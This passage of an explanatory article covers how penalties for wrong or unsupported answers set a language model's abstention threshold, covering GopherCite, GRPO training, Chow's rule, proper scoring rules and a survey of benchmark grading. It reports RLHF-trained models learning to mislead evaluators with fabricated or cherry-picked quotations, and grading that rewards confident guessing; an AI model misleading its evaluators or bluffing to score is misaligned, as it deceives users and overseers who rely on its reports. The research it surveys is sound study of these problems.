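# Setting the penalty for failed verification: abstention and hedging in AI models

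## Answers, support and the choice to abstain

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually answer a factual question whether or not it has good grounds for the answer. Researchers call the plausible but false answers hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to ask the model for support, meaning a quotation, citation, calculation or other evidence that somebody can use to check the answer, and then score the result. An answer that passes the check earns points, and one that fails loses points. The number of points lost is the penalty for failed verification. Declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, normally scores zero. Developers can use such a score to grade a finished model or as the reward that trains one. Too small a penalty encourages guessing, while too large a penalty encourages the model to abstain or give vague answers.

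Suppose a user asks when the ship Hector arrived in Pictou, a town in Nova Scotia. A model might answer 15 September 1773 and quote a web page about the landing that gives the date. It might say "some time in the eighteenth century", which is true and of little use. That is a hedged answer, one that commits to less through vagueness, qualifiers or several alternatives. It might say "I don't know". It might also give a wrong date, or the right date with a quotation that has nothing to do with it. With L standing for the penalty, the usual scores are these:

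| Outcome | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, support passes the check | "15 September 1773", with a quotation that gives the date | 1 |
| Wrong answer | "June 1801", with any quotation | −L |
| Support that the check cannot confirm | "15 September 1773", with a quotation about another ship | −L |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hedged answer | "Some time in the eighteenth century" | Depends on the scoring rule |

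A correct date with a useless quotation receives the full penalty because the check often has to rely on the quotation alone. Nobody has an answer key for most of the questions that users ask, and a reader who cannot confirm the date cannot tell it from an invented one. With a penalty of L = 1, a failed answer cancels one good answer, and with L = 3 it cancels three. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of passing exceeds L/(1+L), as derived in the next section.

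### Why the support needs a check

Citations can persuade users even when they don't support the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. Users favoured answers with more citations. For a sample of about 800 conversations, an automated pipeline sorted the citations by whether the cited page supported the claim. User preference was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (regression coefficient of 0.27) as with supporting ones (0.29). These are correlations, so other features of answers with many citations may explain part of the effect.

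An experiment supports this. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, and holding the mouse over a link counted as checking. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

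Training a model on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with rewards that imitate human judgement, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each of its answers about a long text. The training barely changed how often the model was correct, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. Evaluators found the trained model's fabricated evidence more convincing than the untrained model's, and some of its quotations were real but cherry-picked. When the team trained the model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the main argument for basing the reward on a check of the evidence, not on how convincing the evidence seems.

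Expert raters do better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources. These raters preferred a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall. *SciArena* (2025), the project that gathered the comparisons, also found a clear preference for correctly attributed citations. So some raters are not fooled by bad evidence, but expertise and access to the sources are expensive to supply for every training example. Using a language model as the judge does not help if it cannot open the sources. The four model judges that Hou and colleagues tested favoured varied citations more strongly than the humans did, although they could not verify any of them.

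The check also has to test whether a source supports the claim, not just whether the source exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, as research agents and examined their citations. For the commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a comparison with the page. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left the judging model uncertain. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% as the permitted number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, although its links still worked and remained relevant. In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that almost every citation existed, but that 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims. A model rewarded only for citing real sources would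 have been rewarded for all of those. The judging models also make mistakes. In the biomedical audit, a non-expert human spot-check flagged fewer citations than the model judge had, and agreement between the two was modest.

### Why failure costs more than silence

A user who hears "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but one who gets a wrong date with a quotation attached will probably believe it, because people rarely check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into accurate ones, errors and abstentions, and states that errors are worse than abstentions.

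Scoring wrong answers and abstentions both at zero also creates an incentive to guess, because a guess can gain points but never lose them. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it names any date, and no chance if it says "I don't know." Even a very small penalty for wrong answers would make abstaining the better choice here. With a penalty of L, the guess has an expected score of 1/365 − (364/365)L, which is negative when L exceeds 1/364.

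Any single score sets the value of an abstention relative to correct and wrong answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that plain accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, hallucination rate scores it the same as a correct one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate scores it halfway between the two. In the notation above, plain accuracy is L = 0 and accuracy minus hallucination rate is L = 1.

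Two measurements describe how a model uses the option to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy when answering is the share of those answers that are correct. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why both are necessary. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, so its coverage was 48% and its accuracy when answering was about 46%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its accuracy when answering was about 24%. The older model is two points ahead on plain accuracy, but it falls behind with any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer. At L = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, while a model that abstained on every question would score 0.

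A model can inflate its accuracy on the questions it answers by abstaining from all but the easiest ones. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) therefore lists measures that combine this accuracy with coverage, such as the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its accuracy above a set level.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated even if it has little knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can say so when asked a question in that language. A model can also rank its answers well from least to most reliable while overstating its confidence in all of them. Ranking is enough for a rule such as "skip the worst third", but to follow a particular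 penalty, the model has to determine whether an answer's probability of being correct meets the threshold that the penalty sets.

### GopherCite, an early example

DeepMind's GopherCite, now mostly of historical interest, brought quotation, checking and abstention together in 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question to Google Search, showed the model the resulting documents and drew many candidate answers, up to 64 for one question. Each candidate consisted of a claim, a page title and a quotation, in a fixed syntax. Software could restrict the model's output while it was quoting, so that the words matched the source exactly. (The Hector question and its quotation come from GopherCite's published examples.)

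An exact match confirms that a quotation exists, but the team paid human raters to judge whether it supports the claim. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They also chose the better of two answers. The team used about 33,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer raters will prefer, and the system returned the candidate with the highest predicted score. Both the raters and the reward model had only the quoted part of a page, so neither could detect when the rest of the page contradicted it.

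GopherCite's language model always produced an answer, but the system replied "I don't know" if the best candidate's learned score fell below a fixed threshold. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, raters found 80% of answers both plausible and supported when the system answered every question, and just over 90% when it answered only the 70% with the highest scores. On 121 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the figure rose from 67% to just over 80%. The samples are small, with margins of six or seven points on the figures for answering every question. Still, the learned score identified bad answers better than the language model's probabilities did.

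Whether that trade was worth making depends on the penalty, L. In round figures, attempting all of a hundred Natural Questions queries yields 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while attempting 70 yields 63 good and 7 bad. Abstaining on the other 30 therefore withholds 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. Under the scoring above, this raises the score only if L is greater than about 1.3. On ELI5, where the system withheld about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, any L above roughly 0.6 is enough.

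GopherCite's training did penalize failed checks. The team subtracted 2 points when a sample broke the syntax, named a page not among the documents, misquoted the source, or left the claim or the quotation empty. They also tried 3 but kept 2. This penalty is not equivalent to L = 2, because it applied to form and because good answers were rewarded on the reward model's scale instead of with a fixed 1.

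A supported answer is not always true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues note that the format encourages such errors, since hardly any document states that the drink does not make wings grow. A model penalized for failing a check learns to pass that check, even if it measures support rather than truth.

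Later systems moved more of this into the training reward. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards correct answers with proper citations, and refusals when the documents don't contain the answer. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judging model gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *GRACE* (2026) scores both the extracted evidence and the answer by their overlap with reference texts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a search agent with separate rewards for the outcome and the citations. It penalizes irrelevant citations because the agent could otherwise cite every document it found.

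### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring answers the model generates, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The training program samples some answers, a reward function scores each one, and an update adjusts the model's parameters to make better-rewarded answers more likely. Abstention is one response the model may sample, and it becomes more or less likely depending on its reward, like any other response.

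The update needs a standard of comparison, since a score of 0 may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Older methods trained an extra network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average instead. Each answer's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of its push, is

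A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose the model answers the Hector question eight times, with two correct answers, two abstentions and four failures. The advantages then depend on L as follows:

| Response | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.26 |
| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
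| Failed | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

Without a penalty, training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong date. With a penalty of L = 1, it encourages abstention on this question because the group's average reward is below zero. On an easier question with six correct answers and two abstentions, the average is 0.75, so the same rule discourages abstention. Only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, so scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for correct, abstaining and wrong responses give the same advantages as 1, 0 and −1. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

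GRPO scores each answer by comparing it with other samples for the same question, so it tends to use many samples, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a small model to find the paper that a passage cites, uses only eight, with a right-or-wrong reward.

A model trained only to maximise reward may develop odd habits, such as giving one stock reply that happens to score well. Most training recipes therefore add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own outputs, where π is the probability the trained model gives an output and π_ref is the probability the reference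 model gives it. It is zero when the two models' probabilities agree. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) and subtracts the result from the quantity being maximised, so a large change in behaviour is favoured only if it adds enough reward to outweigh the subtraction. GopherCite's training used such a term to stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Some later recipes, such as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), leave it out for simplicity and to save memory.

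*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradients from the reward and the KL term both shrink as the probability of answering approaches 0 or 1. Both may therefore do little to correct a model that has drifted into refusing nearly everything, although practitioners often think of the KL term as an anchor.

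## The confidence a penalty demands

A model with a candidate answer can either give it or abstain. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, and assume for now that the check never makes a mistake, so correct answers always pass and wrong ones always fail. The answer then earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

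Abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score when (1 + L)p − L is greater than 0, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, t. When p equals t, the two choices are worth the same. Rearranging t = L/(1 + L) gives the penalty for a desired threshold, L = t/(1 − t), which is the threshold written as odds. For example, a threshold of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, so the penalty is 3.

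| Penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Chance of error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 moves the threshold only from 90% to 99%, but it cuts the acceptable chance of error from 10% to 1%. OpenAI's 2025 paper has a misprint that pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. The paper's own formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold, while a penalty of 2 requires a confidence of only 67%.

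The expected score of answering also equals (1 + L)(p − t). At L = 3, answering with 80% confidence gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

### Chow's rule

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published the standard treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Such a machine estimates the probability of each possible character and picks the most probable one. Under Chow's rule, it rejects the case, making no decision, if that character's probability falls below a threshold. Chow proved that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer cases.

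Any model that doesn't use a single confidence cutoff can reduce its expected errors without answering fewer questions. Suppose a model answers one question at 60% confidence and declines another at 80%. If it answered the second and declined the first, its expected errors on the pair would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), describing Chow's result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, explain that the best cutoff depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this penalty-based model. Under the present scores, an abstention loses 1 point relative to a correct answer and an error loses 1 + L, so the model should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + L). This is the earlier threshold, restated as a chance of error.

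Chow also derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. If the threshold rises slightly, the newly declined questions are those that were just above it, and each had a chance of error of about 1 − t. At a threshold of 75%, declining four more such questions removes one wrong answer and three correct ones. With L = 3, the penalty avoided equals the points lost, so 75% is the right cutoff. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone. In principle, a developer could therefore predict a model's errors at any threshold without an answer key, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

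### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, so 38 of its 40 most confident answers would be correct, and so on down the list. If it follows the rule exactly, these are the expected results:

| Penalty (L) | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers withheld |
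|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 82.5% | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 16 |
| 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 32 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 70 |

With the 75% threshold at L = 3, only a tenth of the answers are wrong rather than a quarter, because 75% is the minimum confidence for answering and most answers are well above it. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the general result that if the model knows its true probability of being correct and follows the rule, its accuracy when answering is at least the threshold, t. They describe this as ideal behaviour, since a trained model may do neither.

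In the bottom row, the model is right to answer nothing, because it isn't 99% confident in any answer. Answering the 40 questions it is most confident about would earn 38 points and lose 198. In this example, the model stops answering altogether once L exceeds 19, the penalty that requires 95% confidence.

### Other scores with the same threshold

A test can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, then the expected score from answering is p, so the model should again answer when p is greater than t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call the two schemes "strategically equivalent" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the penalty scheme. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention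 scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), which equals −L.

In the 100-question example with L = 3, the model's expected score is 54 − (3 × 6) = 36. If each of its 40 abstentions earned 0.75 and each error scored zero, its expected score would be 54 + 30 = 84. Subtracting 0.75 for each of the 100 questions leaves 9, and dividing by 0.25 gives 36 again. Kalai and colleagues used abstention credit in their experiments because they considered it simpler to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess scores better on average only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In a small comparison, describing the same thresholds as error penalties gave similar results.

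As with the training updates described earlier, only the relative spacing of the scores matters. Adding the same number to all three, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves a rational answerer's choices unchanged. For a scheme that awards C for a correct answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer, with C the largest and W the smallest, the threshold is

t = (A − W)/(C − W).

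An exam that awards 4 points for a correct answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank has a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess among five options has an expected score of zero. The penalty is a quarter of the reward, which makes L = 0.25. Changing only one of the scores moves the threshold. Starting from L = 3, for example, doubling the reward for correct answers lowers it from 75% to 60%.

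As t approaches 1, the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit, so He and colleagues consider multiplying all the scores by 1 − t. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and an abstention still earns 0. The threshold doesn't change, and the expected score for answering becomes p − t. The scale can still matter in training if one model must learn several thresholds at once, because questions with larger rewards can dominate the updates.

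### The cost of the wrong penalty

A penalty that differs from the real cost of an error produces the wrong policy. Suppose that in the 100-question example a wrong answer does as much harm as three correct answers do good, and abstaining does neither. Scoring each policy by that true cost gives:

| Penalty the model follows | Correct | Wrong | Value when an error really costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
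| 0 | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| 1 | 66 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 54 | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | 38 | 2 | 32 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct penalty necessarily does best. Using L = 9 lowers the score by 4 points because the model withholds the 20 answers in which it has 80% confidence, each worth 0.2 points. Using L = 1 lowers it by 12 points because the model gives the 20 answers in which it has 60% confidence, each of which loses 0.6 points. With no penalty, the model does more harm than if it had never answered.

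Whether a penalty that is too high is safer than one that is too low depends on how the model's confidence is spread. If the 80% group were at 85% and the 60% group at 70%, the policies induced by L = 3, L = 9 and L = 1 would be worth 40, 32 and 36 points, so the penalty that was too high (L = 9) would do more damage than the one that was too low (L = 1). The damage depends on how many questions lie between the right threshold and the wrong one, and on how far they are from the right one.

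This also means that small mistakes in the penalty do little harm. In the original example, any L between 1.5 and 4 leads to the same 60 answers, because no question has a confidence between 60% and 80%. A real model's confidence would be spread more evenly, so its policy would change more gradually, but a slightly wrong penalty would affect only questions where answering and abstaining are worth nearly the same. Choosing L in practice requires an estimate of how much harm a wrong answer does, which the formula does not supply.

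### Rational and excessive abstention

An abstention is excessive only when the answer's true probability of being correct is above the threshold, so withholding correct answers does not by itself show that a model is too cautious. At L = 3, the model in the example abstains on 40 questions. If it had answered them, it would have got 16 right and 24 wrong, and the wrong answers would have lost it 72 points.

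A model can apply the wrong threshold even when the penalty is right, because it acts on its own estimate of p. With L still at 3, an overconfident model that rates the 60% questions at 80% will answer them and get 66 correct and 14 wrong, for 24 points. An underconfident model that rates the 80% questions at 70% will decline them and get 38 correct and 2 wrong, for 32 points. Penalties of 1 and 9 produced these same results in a calibrated model, so a developer can't tell from the number of answers and abstentions whether the penalty or the model's confidence is at fault.

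Kalai and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in practice. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring stated in each question. At L = 1 the models averaged between 0.14 and 0.46 points per question. At L = 3 and L = 9 all four averages were below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. A calibrated model that follows the rule answers only when its expected score is positive, so it should not average below zero over thousands of questions. A model that ignored the instructions could also score below zero, but these models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough.

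If a model consistently overstates its confidence, a larger penalty can compensate. Suppose that answers it rates at 90% are correct 75% of the time. A developer who wants a true threshold of 75% could set L = 9, so that the model answers only when it rates its confidence at 90% or more. This works less well when the error varies by subject. If the model overrates its knowledge of dates but judges its chemistry correctly, a penalty large enough to limit its wrong answers about dates will also make it withhold good answers about chemistry.

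The same problem arises in image classification. Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of image. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate penalty for each kind of question, though better calibration would address the errors themselves.

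### Why a single penalty cannot measure confidence

With L = 3, a rational model answers at 76% confidence and also at 99%, and the score treats both answers the same way. An observer learns only that the model's confidence was above 75% each time. Asking again under other penalties narrows the range: if the model answers at L = 3 and abstains at L = 9, its confidence should be between 75% and 90%. A more direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number and score that number.

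The obvious way to score stated confidence encourages exaggeration. Suppose a model states a confidence c and earns c points if its answer is correct and 1 − c if it is wrong. If the answer has an 80% chance of being correct, stating 80% earns an average of (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68 points, while stating 100% earns 0.80, the highest possible average.

Statisticians call a score proper if nobody can expect to gain by reporting something other than their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), where S(P, Q) is the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities P and believes Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, which makes the true belief the only best report. Higher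 scores are better in this definition, but most newer work reverses the sign and treats scores as losses to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a single answer it can be written as

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected score works out as

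1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when c = p. If the true probability is 80%, stating 80% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 60% or 100% earns 0.80. Gneiting and Raftery's version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which doubles the penalty for a yes-or-no event, but the best confidence to state is still p.

The three-outcome score is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the model states a confidence and software gives the answer only if that confidence exceeds t. Reporting the true probability always leads to the right decision, so the model cannot gain by misreporting. But at L = 3, a model with a true probability of 80% would score the same by stating 76% or 99%, since the software would give the answer in either case.

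A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Mark Schervish relates the two kinds of score. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of single-threshold decisions, and it is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. The three-outcome score puts all its weight on one threshold. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1, as though the model had to use one stated confidence to decide whether to answer at every possible penalty.

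Suppose the true probability is 80%, the model states 90%, and answers receive the rescaled scores from earlier, 1 − t if correct and −t if wrong. The exaggeration makes no difference at thresholds below 80% or above 90%. At each threshold t in between, the model answers when it should have abstained and loses t − 0.8 on average. These losses add up to 0.005 over the interval, and doubling that gives 0.01, the Brier score's average penalty for the exaggeration, (0.9 − 0.8)². The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, puts far more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1. It therefore penalizes false certainty much more severely, and a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence receives a score of minus infinity.

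Under the Brier score, a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns the same full point as a correct answer stated with 100%. The training method proposed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore adds a separate reward for being correct.

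## Why grading without credit for abstention rewards guessing

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold is zero, and a model gets its best expected score by answering everything. In OpenAI's September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that most influential tests of language models work this way, and that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and argue that later training fails to remove them because of how models are graded.

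### How pretraining produces errors

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text. A model that always output "I don't know" or only repeated true sentences from its training data would never state a falsehood, but it would be bad at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore work out how many errors a model must make if it predicts text well, even when its training data contain no errors.

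Their proof compares generating true statements with recognising them. Suppose a classifier sees a valid statement from the training distribution half the time and a randomly chosen false one the other half, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The theorem is

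error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid ones. The factor of 2 comes from false statements that the classifier accepts. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The subtracted terms allow for valid statements that the classifier rejects.

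For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The term δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to the set of accepted statements and the probability that set has in the training distribution. This difference should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large difference could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down.

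Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so a model cannot distinguish a person's true birthday from false ones if the date never appears in its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With a billion training examples, corrections lower the exact bound to about 19%, less δ. The bound is nearly tight, since a model that memorised every date it had seen and guessed the others at random could keep its error rate to about 20%.

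Later training can replace the false dates with "I don't know", so a finished model need not hallucinate. Its output then no longer matches the statistics of its training text, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to be poorly calibrated, by which they mean only that δ is large. The confidence the model states can still be calibrated in the sense used earlier.

This account explains invented citations less well. A published work usually appears many times in the training data, on personal web pages, CVs and publication servers, yet language models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model asked to support a claim may incorrectly cite even sources that appear often in its training data.

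### Observation 1

After pretraining, developers make a model into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training, and measure the result with benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response either 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. The test-taker knows that the grader is binary but can only assign probabilities to which answers earn the point. Their Observation 1 is that, whatever those probabilities are, the best response is never an abstention.

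Every possible grader accepts at least one response that isn't an abstention, so some answer is certain to be right. The answers' individual chances of being right therefore add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many possible answers, at least one has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, which is better than the 0 for abstaining.

If there are n possible answers, the best guess has at least a 1/n chance of being right. That advantage may be tiny on any one question, but it adds up over thousands. OpenAI's preprint points out that this also applies to models that search the web, because a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when a search turns up nothing useful.

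The proof assumes that an acceptable answer other than abstaining exists. The Bias Benchmark for QA, however, includes questions such as which of two people seen running from a bombing planted the bomb, where the correct answer is "I don't know", so abstaining earns the point. The proof also assumes that wrong answers carry no penalty.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, the team examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and have three in common. The other two are SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. That makes ten benchmarks in all:

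| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Match with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks that the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
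| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Ten-point scale, graded by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading, and none gives full credit for "I don't know". WildBench, the one non-binary benchmark, uses real user chats. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

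Several of these benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, giving a bluff an extra chance of earning the point. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

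The team chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the survey describes what headline scores reward rather than what all tests reward. HELM contains hundreds of other evaluations, and some accept "I don't know". Developers also report other measures. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where the "net score" subtracts a point for each wrong answer (a penalty of L = 1).

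### From test scores to model behaviour

The SimpleQA figures given earlier for two OpenAI models come from OpenAI's blog post, and Kalai and colleagues later ran the same comparison again. Scores are per hundred questions:

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |
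| Blog post, 2025 | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| *Nature*, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| *Nature*, 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 |

At L = 0, o4-mini leads by 2 points in one run and 4.6 in the other, although it gives about three or four times as many wrong answers as the newer model. At L = 1, the newer model leads by about 50 points in both runs.

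Kalai and colleagues also repeated the test with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then abstained on only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for the older o4-mini. o4-mini had led in the original test because it guessed more often.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate GPT-5-mini's withheld answers would have been. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions. About one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so withholding them all would score better than giving them all if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 0.1.

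Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives the model this incentive directly, as in the earlier GRPO example. Kalai and colleagues add that grading can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark, because developers compare scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A technique that makes a model abstain when unsure usually lowers its accuracy, which gives developers a reason to reject the technique. In the *Nature* experiment, a simple check for consistent answers reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models.

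This part of the argument has less direct support than Observation 1. Developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but the argument doesn't include a measure of how often they act on it. The incentive probably matters, but developers can resist it. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA. OpenAI also acknowledges in its blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

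### Changing the main tests

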